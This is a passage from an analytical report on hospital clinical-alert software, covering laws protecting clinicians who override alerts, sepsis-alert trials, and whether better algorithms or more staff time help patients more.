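Each employer would have to set up a committee on the software with at least as many non-managers as managers, and with members from any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would meet at least every three months to review how the employer's policies were working and suggest improvements, which the employer would have to consider but could reject entirely. Much like the trainee doctors at Wake Forest, frontline staff would be guaranteed a say but would have no authority to tune the alerts.

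Under the bill, employers could not punish a clinician for an override that met these conditions. Punishment would include dismissal, a worse work schedule, a missed promotion and a poor performance review. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue, and courts could award them lost pay plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each punished override, and $10,000 to $100,000 if the employer retaliated against them for complaining.

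The burden of proof favours the clinician, because complaints to the Department of Labor would follow the existing rules for airline whistleblowers. Under those rules, employees have to show only that the protected act contributed to their punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them in the same way anyway. Clinicians could sue only over retaliation, so they would depend on federal health officials or their state to enforce the clauses on timely override, data and committees.

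Such broad protection could make it hard to correct a clinician who often overrides alerts wrongly. If a hospital found this pattern by reading charts and raised it in a performance review, a clinician who sincerely believed each override was appropriate could call the review retaliation under the bill. An explicit exception for fair chart review would solve this.

The bill states that it does not shield clinicians from malpractice or negligence claims over an override, and its limits on data sharing don't apply in such cases. A patient's lawyer could therefore use override records that the clinician's own manager might not be allowed to see.

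### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a narrower bill, AB 2575, on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have made it state policy that workers who give direct patient care are free to use their professional judgement within their scope of practice. It would also have barred employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, a decision support system.

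The U.S. Senate bill protects clinicians who override an alert, but not those who follow one. AB 2575 would have barred employers from punishing a nurse merely for following an alert that proved wrong or rejecting one that proved right, so neither choice would have been safer for the nurse's career, at least on paper.

The bill still required workers to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except policies that required them to accept the software's output or forbade them to override it. An employer could not have defended a punishment just by pointing to such a policy. This exception bears directly on the situation at UC Davis.

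The word "solely" was the bill's main weakness, because a manager who wants to punish a nurse for an override can usually find another reason, such as a late note or a rude remark to a colleague. *AB 2575* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing, lists the word among the amendments that the bill's author, Liz Ortega, accepted to address critics' concerns.

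According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because the standard was impractical and because the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to try again.

The final text already partly addressed the objection about expertise. It did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a finding of retaliation would not have settled any malpractice case. But the commissioner would still have had to decide why the employer acted. If a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse for poor care and the nurse blamed the override, the commissioner would have struggled to choose between them without forming some view of the care. A new bill could let the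 commissioner consult an independent clinician and adopt the federal test of whether the override contributed to the punishment.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored AB 2575. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes nurses as the last line of defence against errors and accuses employers of wanting machines to overrule them. In the April analysis, Ortega adds that employers press health workers to defer to software that may be opaque or biased, and that workers risk blame when they follow bad advice. These claims about incentives are plausible, but neither document gives figures on how often employers punish an override.

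Hospitals, health insurers and technology groups opposed the bill. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also opposed it, so clinicians were divided. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from the opposing coalition dated 18 August, argues that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override potentially life-saving information. It also argues that a hospital would risk a lawsuit if it used peer review or discipline to deal with a clinician's mistake.

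The letter predates the last three rounds of amendments, and its criticism applies poorly to the final text. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who ignored obvious signs of sepsis, because of the word "solely" and the duty to meet the standard of care. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, a summary posted after the veto, describes the bill as forbidding adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", without mentioning either limit. The argument about peer review is stronger against the federal bill, which has neither limit.

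The coalition also complained about paperwork. Earlier versions required hospitals to give staff detailed information about each tool, and the June text of the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) would have let clinicians request a list of every system in use, with a summary of how each had performed in testing. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the final vote. Removing them would have spared hospitals some work, but a nurse who doesn't know how often an alert is wrong has less basis for deciding whether to reject it, and less evidence to show a jury afterwards.

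### Who pays when nobody overrides a bad recommendation

AB 2575 also dealt with cases where a clinician follows bad advice from software and a patient is harmed. If the patient sues the hospital or the software's developer, the defendant can try to argue that the clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that frees the defendant from liability. The bill would have barred that argument.

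Existing California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, however, a developer or hospital can still try to put all the blame on the clinician. Madeleine Elish, whose work at Duke appeared in the previous section, has called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

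The clause would have done more to protect patients' claims against companies than to protect clinicians. A developer could not have escaped liability merely by blaming the nurse, but a defendant could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault, so the nurse could have shared the blame. The clause also would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

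### What California enacted instead

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to "take reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed provider, acting within their scope of practice, "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision support system's output informs a patient's care (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). These facilities also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed staff.

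Summaries of the law make it look stronger than it is. Holland & Knight describe a duty to ensure that the provider exercises independent judgement, but the statute protects only the provider's ability to do so. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists the law under a heading about empowering doctors to "make the final call", a phrase that does not appear in the duty itself. The protection also covers licensed nurses and pharmacists.

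The statute doesn't settle whether a hospital has taken reasonable steps if its software has an override button and its policy permits clinicians to use it. A hospital could argue that this is enough, while a nurse could argue that nobody retains independent judgement under threat of discipline. The statute doesn't ban retaliation or create a complaint procedure for staff. Medical boards can act against doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can seek a court order where a violation amounts to practising without a licence, but the new section sets no fine for a hospital that only makes overriding difficult.

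The law's opponents had largely dropped their objections by the time it passed. California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language newspaper report, lists the doctors' association as neutral too. It also reports that spokespeople for the bill's author and the nurses' association gave no example of a current use that the law would stop. This suggests few hospitals expect to change much.

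AB 1979 also does not cover many common alerts. It applies to AI systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, the same definition the vetoed bill used. A sepsis model plainly fits that definition, but a drug warning produced by looking up two drug names in a table probably does not. Most of the overrides in the studies described earlier were of such warnings.

Two other laws signed that month may help slightly. From July 2027, SB 947 will prohibit employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. If a program scored nurses on their override rates, a manager would need other evidence, such as a supervisor's review, before acting on the score. This is a useful check on surveillance, but a supervisor who already believes the score can easily write a review that supports it. SB 503 requires hospitals to monitor decision support systems for biased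 effects and to reduce them. Holland & Knight mention no role for frontline clinicians in that work.

### Europe, US certification and union contracts

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output.

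The hospital chooses those people. It could appoint the ward nurse who receives the alert, or a medical director who never sees the patient. "Support" could include time away from other duties, and Article 26(2) comes closer than any of the American texts to requiring response capacity. But the Act sets no staffing level or response time. It protects people who report violations, but does not specifically ban punishing someone for an override.

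*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the *National Law Review*, reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026. The law postponed hospitals' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A sepsis model that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

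In the United States, a 2024 federal rule on certified record software addresses how alerts are tuned rather than clinicians' refusal to follow them. To keep their certification, vendors had to let users send electronic feedback on alerts based on published evidence, and let hospitals export that feedback with the user's name and action. The requirement did not cover predictive models. Hospitals had no duty to read the feedback, and the exported file contains the kind of named data that the U.S. Senate bill would restrict. In December 2025 the government proposed cutting back its rules on decision support, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on the rule.

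Unions can also bargain for protection, as nurses in New York did when they negotiated AI clauses in their 2026 contracts. One practical advantage of a contract over a statute is that a union can take a grievance to an arbitrator without waiting for a regulator. But the protection depends on the contract's wording. A promise to consult nurses before buying software, for example, does not give them the right to refuse an alert during a shift. Unions could also bargain for a minimum number of staff to answer alerts, which no legislature has required so far.

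The table compares the statutes and bills by the powers they give to clinicians.

| | Status | Refuse an alert | Change the rule | Time to assess | Ban on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill, S. 2997 | Introduced October 2025 | Yes, in a timely manner | Advice through a committee | None | Yes, for overrides |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed September 2026 | Declared as state policy | None | None | Yes, if the override or reliance is the sole reason |
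| California AB 1979 | Takes effect January 2027 | Employer must take reasonable steps | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for those assigned to oversight | None | "Necessary support", undefined | None specific to overrides |
| US certification rule, as issued in 2024 | Cutbacks proposed December 2025 | None | Feedback on some alerts | None | None |

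None of these texts gives frontline clinicians the power to change a shared rule or guarantees them enough time to examine a patient before rejecting an alert.

### Effects on patients

No study could yet have shown how most of these measures affect patients, because AB 2575 failed, S. 2997 is only a proposal, and the main duties in California and Europe do not yet apply. The case for them rests on the assumption that fear makes clinicians follow wrong alerts and that they would make better decisions without that fear.

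The UC Davis case illustrates clinicians' fear of overriding alerts, and the juror studies suggest that this fear is reasonable. The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians would make better decisions without it. Most overrides in the intensive care study at Brigham and Women's were sound, which is a good reason to allow them. But those clinicians were already free enough to override thousands of alerts, so the study can't show what more fearful clinicians would do if they had more protection. They might override more false alerts, more true ones, or both.

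Researchers could test the effect of these protections by comparing California hospitals with similar hospitals in other states before and after January 2027, although AB 1979 is so vague that many hospitals may change nothing. A better comparison would follow individual hospitals that adopt a real ban on retaliation, either in a contract or in their own policy. Both comparisons would require reading the charts of patients whose clinicians followed an alert as well as those whose clinicians overrode one. When nurses comply out of fear, the patients harmed are those who get tests or drugs they did not need, and a review of overrides alone would miss them.

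## Do institutional changes help more than better algorithms?

The case for giving clinicians more authority, time and protection would be stronger if these measures helped patients more than a better algorithm would. None of the trials described so far compared the two directly by giving some wards a more accurate alert and others a better-organised response to the old one. The comparison therefore has to be indirect, and some of the indirect evidence favours the algorithm.

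### What a fair test would need

A group of hospitals could test the claim by randomly assigning wards to four groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would get a more accurate model, the third an institutional change, such as a nurse with time to respond, and the fourth both. The hospitals would have to randomise wards instead of patients because a ward can't give its nurses extra time for only half of its patients. Researchers would then compare one outcome, such as deaths within 30 days, among all patients on the wards. Counting only patients with an alert would be misleading because the new model would flag different patients.

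The trial needs the fourth group because the effect of each change may depend on the other. Accurate alerts achieve little if no nurse is free to answer them, and freeing a nurse doesn't help much if the alerts point to the wrong patients. Measuring this dependence takes about four times as many patients as measuring the effect of either change alone, if the effects are equally large.

Which change helps more would also depend on the size of each. Doubling the staff would probably help more than slightly improving a model, while a far better model would help more than an extra hour of nursing a week. A trial would be fairer if the two changes cost the same.

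Hospitals usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviewed 17 studies of manual screening, and in 11 of them the hospital introduced other measures at the same time, such as a new treatment protocol. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but this average can't show how much of the reduction came from detecting sepsis and how much from the response.

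Comparing hospitals with different algorithms doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the hospital's response either. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups, three of which had introduced sepsis screening tools, each with its own algorithm. After the researchers allowed for existing trends, deaths had fallen significantly in two of the three. The third may have had a worse algorithm, a worse response, or patients whom neither could help.

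### One sepsis model at two hospitals

Epic's first sepsis model did badly in a test at one hospital but well in a trial at another, which seems to show that how a hospital organises its use of the model matters more than the model's accuracy.

The bad result came from the University of Michigan, before its committee switched the alerts off. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's C statistic was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold, the model had 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity. In 1,000 stays, it would have flagged about 22 of the 66 with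 sepsis and set off about 159 false alerts.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

The good result came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland that mainly serves poorer patients. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes how a committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists, infection specialists and informatics staff prepared for the alert. They ran the model silently for nine months, agreed on a standard response to sepsis that involved pharmacists, and trained the staff. They then randomised emergency patients by the last digit of an internal identification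 number. For half the patients, an alert appeared on the department's patient board and a pharmacist received a message, while for the other half the software recorded the alert without displaying it.

PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes how a pharmacist reviewed the chart and spoke to the emergency clinician. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

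| August to December 2019 | Alert displayed and pharmacist notified | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 |
| Median hours from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Median hours from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Median hours from order to first dose | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% |

Treatment times and days out of hospital differed statistically significantly between the groups, but deaths did not (P = 0.086). Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to about the same share of patients in both groups, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more people. The effect on antibiotic times was somewhat larger among the 341 patients whose alert came before their antibiotics (2.7 hours compared with 3.6), as expected if the alert caused the faster treatment.

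However, faster antibiotics may not explain the extra days at home. The correlation between the two was −0.18, so differences in antibiotic timing account for only about 3% of the variation in days out of hospital. The same staff treated both groups of patients, so the display may also have drawn their attention towards one group and away from the other, which would make the alert look more effective than it was.

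The two results conflict less than they seem to because Wong and colleagues measured how accurately the model identified sepsis, while MetroHealth tested whether clinicians did better when they saw its alerts. Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that a validation study doesn't show what a physician can do with a model. An alert that is usually wrong can still help if checking it is quick and treating a true case early matters a great deal.

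The model also seems to have worked better at MetroHealth. In the silent test, it had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4%. Those figures are for predicting death or at least three days in intensive care among emergency patients with a suspected infection, so they aren't directly comparable with Michigan's. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites C statistics for the model that range from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, so the same software may perform very differently at different hospitals.

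Both groups at MetroHealth also had the new standard response to sepsis, so the trial measured only what the alert and the pharmacist's message added to that response. It did not test how well the alert would have worked without the standard response, or how much the response achieved on its own.

The results weakly suggest that the pharmacist contributed. The model had already made its prediction by the time a clinician ordered antibiotics, yet the time from order to first dose was shorter when the alert was displayed. Pharmacists can shorten that time, but nurses who saw the alert could have done so too. *Introduction of an emergency medicine pharmacist-led sepsis alert* reports that the share of patients who had blood cultures within an hour rose from 52.5% to 85.6% after another emergency department involved a pharmacist early in its response to sepsis. That was a before-and-after study,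 and the pharmacist was one part of a wider change. A third group at MetroHealth, with the alert on the board but no message to the pharmacist, would have given better evidence of the pharmacist's effect.

A hospital in Brazil changed how it routed sepsis warnings over ten years. Westphal, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, report that the median time from triage to diagnosis was 19 hours 20 minutes at first. It fell to 12 hours 40 minutes once staff looked for sepsis systematically by hand, and to 2 hours 10 minutes when software sent alerts to the hospital's telephone service, which passed them on. The last step both replaced people with software for detecting sepsis and changed who received the warning, so these figures can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the institutional change.

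### A simple rule on Saudi wards

If organisation matters most, a crude alert with a well-planned response should save lives. The largest randomised test of such an alert, the SCREEN trial, ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert rule simple enough to work out on paper. The software gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more, and any reduction in consciousness. It sends an alert when a patient scores two points within 12 hours.

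The response to an alert was more elaborate than the rule that triggered it. The bedside nurse had to tell the medical team and record that a doctor had received the message. The doctor had to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12, but the alert returned each time a doctor chose "remind me later". The charge nurse got a separate notification on a mobile device. Managers could see on a dashboard how many alerts their ward's nurses and doctors had dealt with and how quickly, and they received a report every two weeks.

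SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design across 45 wards, like the Dutch intensive care trial. The software recorded alerts silently in each ward until that ward's turn came. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. In the screening group, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, screening appeared to reduce the risk of death by 15% (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

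The whole benefit therefore depends on the adjustment. Adjusting was justified because the screening periods came later on average, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the screening group had Covid at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But if the statistical model overcorrected for the pandemic, it would have shown a benefit that didn't exist.

The changes in treatment look too small to explain the estimated 15% reduction in deaths. Critical Care Reviews reports one death prevented per 206 patients screened, or about 140 deaths in total. Only 4,299 patients in the screening group had an alert. Compared with control patients who had a silent alert, an extra 7.6% of them received fluids within 12 hours and an extra 8.6% received new antibiotics during their stay, or roughly 330 and 370 people. The alerts would have had to save about one life for every two or three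 of these additional patients, unless they also led staff to treat or watch the others sooner. These figures are unadjusted, so they can't disprove the result.

Patients in the screening group were more likely to need resuscitation, start dialysis, and catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. They were less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

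In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged 73% of the alerts, which suggests that a hospital can change what staff do without an advanced model. But no wards combined a more accurate model with the same response, and none used the rule without the dashboards. Staff at all five hospitals could also attend sepsis training from the start. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that showing a simple alert can affect care than that the organisation around it made the difference.

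### A better model in an unchanged routine

The cleanest example of a change in algorithm comes from four American health systems that replaced Epic's first sepsis model with its second. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 stays after the switch in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The hospitals kept the same workflow and changed only which model triggered alerts, while the old model continued to run silently.

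The second model was more accurate at every site, with a C statistic of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When both models were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first model's. Staff would therefore get roughly half as many alerts for the same number of true cases.

The comparison somewhat favours the new model. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics. The new model's alerts may have prompted clinicians to order both, which would make those alerts look correct. The old model had no such influence. But sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this bias was probably small.

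This study did not measure effects on deaths, and it doesn't show whether patients did better. The model was more accurate but still produced many false alerts. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis. The model also can't predict reliably in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour, before a count was available. Faster blood tests, an institutional change, might help those patients more than a third version of the model.

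Better algorithms also have some trial evidence. Arabi and colleagues describe in their protocol a randomised trial in two intensive care units that compared an ordinary electronic sepsis alert with the same alert plus a machine-learning algorithm. Patients in the machine-learning group stayed 10.3 days on average, against 13.0 with the ordinary alert, and fewer of them died. The difference in stay was large but only just significant (P = 0.04), which suggests the trial was small. Small trials that find large effects often overstate them.

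The same protocol describes a hospital that trained its staff to recognise sepsis and gave nurses the authority to call the rapid response team themselves. The median time from a positive score to the call fell from 11.8 hours to 1.7, and the share of patients who got antibiotics within three hours rose from 60% to 87%. The change in care is impressive, but the study compared the hospital before and after, without a control group, and it tested nurses' new authority together with the training.

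The evidence for the algorithm is stronger here. Its trial and the recent trial of a warning system based on nurses' notes in 74 hospital units were both randomised and measured deaths. The support for giving nurses more authority comes mostly from uncontrolled studies that measured speed. These weaker designs don't show that more authority has no effect, so better studies of it are needed.

### Machine learning that filters medication alerts

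For drug warnings, developers have mostly used machine learning to reduce the number of alerts. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies in a search to May 2023. In the five that reported the effect on the number of alerts, it fell by 14% to 90%. Only two of the ten models were in use with patients, and no study had tested its model at an outside hospital.

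One of the two was MedAware, a commercial system that an Israeli hospital used on an internal medicine ward. It looks for prescriptions that are unusual for the patient and monitors for changes after the patient starts a drug. The hospital's older alerts accompanied 37.1% of prescriptions, and 5.3% of those alerts led to a change. MedAware's alerts accompanied 0.4%, and 43% led to a change. The table converts these percentages into alerts per 1,000 prescriptions.

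| | Older alerts | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | about 59 | about 3 |
| Alerts that changed practice | about 20 | about 2 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 account of several hospitals' safety projects, says MedAware led to over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older system. That figure seems to be the ratio of the two percentages, 43 to 5.3. The older alerts led to more than ten times as many changes in total. A hospital that replaced them with MedAware because of its higher percentage could lose most of these changes.

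The Israeli hospital ran MedAware in addition to its existing alerts. The figures don't show which system prevented more harm, because many of the older system's 20 changes may have been trivial, and one or both of MedAware's two may have prevented serious errors.

The other model in use screened prescriptions for children at a Korean hospital. Alerts fell from 1,613 to 158 a month, but in testing the model missed 19% of prescribing errors.

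A French model had a more convincing advantage over the standard system because it raised both sensitivity, from 69% to 74%, and positive predictive value, from 54% to 74%. But this was a retrospective test at one hospital, and doctors there never acted on the results. The test shows that a better algorithm for drug errors is possible, but it doesn't show that using one improves care.

Some models learn from what clinicians did with past alerts. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) cite their earlier model, which could have hidden 54% of medication alerts in a test while losing only 0.9% of those that clinicians accepted. However, a model trained to predict acceptance also learns clinicians' mistakes. If doctors habitually ignore a warning that they should heed, the model will predict that they'll ignore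 it again and hide it. Such a filter could remove alerts like the QT warning in Rotterdam, which doctors often overrode but nobody wanted to lose.

### Software that suggests changes to alerts

Liu and colleagues tried a safer use of the same data at Vanderbilt. Their software looked for situations in which clinicians hardly ever accepted an alert, and suggested a change for each that people could check, rather than hiding the alerts. For example, if clinicians nearly always dismissed a breast-screening reminder for hospice patients, the software suggested excluding those patients from the reminder.

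The team applied the software to 2,991,823 appearances of 139 alerts in 2019 and 2020. It produced 1,727 suggestions, and the researchers classed 96 as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that Vanderbilt had already made, and clinicians or other staff supported the other 20 in interviews. The 96 suggestions would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

Two alerts account for 256,111 of the 278,807 avoidable appearances, or about 92%. One reminded staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in a bed, and the other warned that a doctor had not finished reviewing the patient's home medications. Ranking alerts by volume, as hospitals already do to choose which to review, would have put both near the top, though it would not have shown when they were useless.

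About 22% of the software's helpful suggestions were changes that human reviewers had missed, even though Vanderbilt was unusually active in cleaning up its alerts. Vanderbilt had also been slow, making only 62% of the helpful changes by 2021. Hospitals that rarely review their alerts might gain more from the software.

Staff also rejected suggestions from the software that would have been dangerous. One would have hidden an alert about patients at risk of suicide from a group of mental health clinicians because they seldom accepted it. The people the researchers consulted thought this was wrong and that the clinicians might need more training. Another would have ended reminders to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, when a patient renewed a prescription. Members of the hospital's committee disagreed about this suggestion, and the committee kept the alert because of a state law.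 The software could detect a pattern of refusal but not whether the refusals were sensible, so the hospital still needed people with the time and authority to decide.

Language models can also take on some of this work. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) used a chatbot to propose improvements to alerts. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarise the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But reading comments and drafting changes accounted for only part of the delay at Brigham and Women's Hospital, where proposals then waited for committees that met monthly. Producing suggestions faster would lengthen the queue of proposals unless the hospital also decided on them faster.

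### Sixty assessments for 135 alerts

The hypothetical sepsis alert from earlier sections can show when a better algorithm would beat more staff time. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. The alert fires 135 times and is right 40 times. If A is the number of alerts, T the number of true ones, and C the number that staff have time to assess, then staff who take alerts in no particular order find

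cases found = T × C ÷ A

as long as C is smaller than A. With time for every alert, they find all T.

With time for 60 assessments, staff find about 18 of the 50 cases. If a better algorithm raises specificity from 90% to 95% without losing any true alerts, the number of alerts falls to about 88 and staff find 27 cases. If staff time doubles instead, they find 36. With both changes, they find all 40 cases the alert can detect. The table shows the results for other amounts of staff time.

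| Cases found, by assessments staff have time for | 30 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alert | 9 | 18 | 27 | 40 |
| Specificity raised to 95% | 14 | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 24 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity raised to 90% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 43 |
| Staff time doubled | 18 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Specificity of 95% and staff time doubled | 27 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Adding staff time helps more than improving the algorithm when staff are short and the new algorithm is only moderately better. The better algorithm helps more when it removes more than half of the alerts without losing true ones, which here requires a specificity above about 97%. At 99% specificity, staff with time for 60 assessments find all 40 cases, four more than they would find with the old alert and twice the time.

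The order also reverses when staff already have time to assess every alert. Adding nurses then finds no more cases through the alert, but using a more sensitive algorithm does. With a sensitivity of 90%, staff who can make 135 assessments find 43 cases, and five more assessments would bring that to 45. The same improvement in the algorithm barely helps a short-staffed hospital, raising the number of cases found from 18 to 19.

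This arithmetic makes Epic's second model look valuable. At the same sensitivity, twice the positive predictive value means half the alerts, so a severely understaffed hospital could gain about as much from replacing the first model as from doubling the time its staff have to respond to alerts. This is a prediction about cases found, and nobody has yet measured it in patients.

The two changes also differ in cost. At 20 minutes per assessment, doubling staff time from enough for 60 assessments to enough for 120 adds 20 hours per 1,000 patients. Raising specificity to 95% gives the same benefit as about 33 extra assessments, or 11 hours of staff time. A hospital that treats many patients can spread the cost of a better model over all of them, but it has to pay for the extra nursing time again with each new group.

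Hospitals that make both changes can easily credit the wrong one. If the better algorithm comes first, it adds nine cases and the extra staff then add 13. If the staff come first, they add 18 and the algorithm adds only four. The total is 22 either way, but a before-and-after study of the algorithm would show a much smaller benefit at the hospital that added staff first. Only a trial with all four groups (neither change, each change alone, and both) would show that the gain from each change depends on the order.

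The table is based on staff picking alerts at random, which overstates the benefit of extra staff. If staff start with the highest-scoring alerts, 60 assessments reach about 30 cases, because the top 58 or so alerts include 30 true ones. Sorting alerts by score therefore reaches 12 more cases than random selection, a larger gain than the algorithm with 95% specificity provides, and takes almost no extra resources. Doubling staff time after that adds only about eight cases.

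The table undervalues staff in another respect. A nurse with spare time may notice some of the ten patients with sepsis who trigger no alert, and can help patients with other problems. The calculation also assumes that every assessment leads to the right decision and that finding a case always helps. If a nurse finds sepsis but can't reach a doctor for two hours, the case still counts as found, though the delay may limit how much the patient benefits.

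Simulations can include such delays. Jung and colleagues at Stanford (2021) simulated a program that used a model to identify hospital patients likely to die within a year, so that staff could discuss wishes for care with them. Limited staff time and early discharge greatly reduced the model's benefit, but following up missed patients after discharge restored some of it. Wornow and colleagues (2023) released APLUS, software that simulates how a model would perform within a particular workflow, and applied it to screening for blocked leg arteries. Such simulations can help a hospital find its bottleneck before it spends money, but their results depend on assumptions about what staff will do and how much each patient benefits.

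### Is tuning an algorithm change?

Tuning is arguably not an institutional change, because a committee that raises a threshold or rewrites a rule has changed the software. If tuning counts as a change to the algorithm, the case for institutional changes loses much of its evidence, including the alert clean-ups and part of the Dutch intensive care trial.

Raising an alert threshold doesn't change any patient's score, so the C statistic stays the same. A better model changes the scores and can reduce both false alerts and missed cases, but someone still has to choose its threshold.

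Each health system has to choose its own alert threshold. In the comparison of Epic's two models, Wong and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed far more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold, even though both used the same product, fitted to their own past records.

The answer depends partly on whether the alert threshold counts as an institutional change or as part of the algorithm. If staff have time for 60 assessments, they find 30 cases with the higher threshold from the earlier example and 27 with the algorithm that has 95% specificity. Counting the threshold as part of the algorithm would credit the software with a gain that the hospital made by matching the number of alerts to the time its staff had.

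Rewriting a rule is different, because it can make the alert more accurate, as a better model would. The trainee doctors at Wake Forest got the cholesterol reminder to require chest pain as well as a raised troponin, so the new rule used more information about the patient. Vanderbilt did the same when it excluded women on the postpartum ward from a warning about painkillers in pregnancy. These are better algorithms, and the hospitals got them because people who knew the work could have the rules changed. The improvement in such cases needed both the authority and the better algorithm, so it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

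Changing staffing, changing override rights, and sending the same alert to a pharmacist as well as a doctor are institutional changes under any definition, because the software can stay the same. The evidence for them is mixed. The two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital found no clear reduction in deaths from sending alerts to either ward nurses or a response team. Kaiser Permanente had a better result, but its program combined a model, remote nurses and protocols.

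A trial could still measure what tuning authority adds beyond the better rules it produces. Some wards would decide on changes to their own alerts, and each would be matched with a ward elsewhere that received the same changes at the same time but had no say in them. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the revised rules, which a central team or a program like Vanderbilt's could supply. If the wards that made the decisions did better, perhaps because clinicians paid more attention to alerts they had helped design, the authority itself would help patients.
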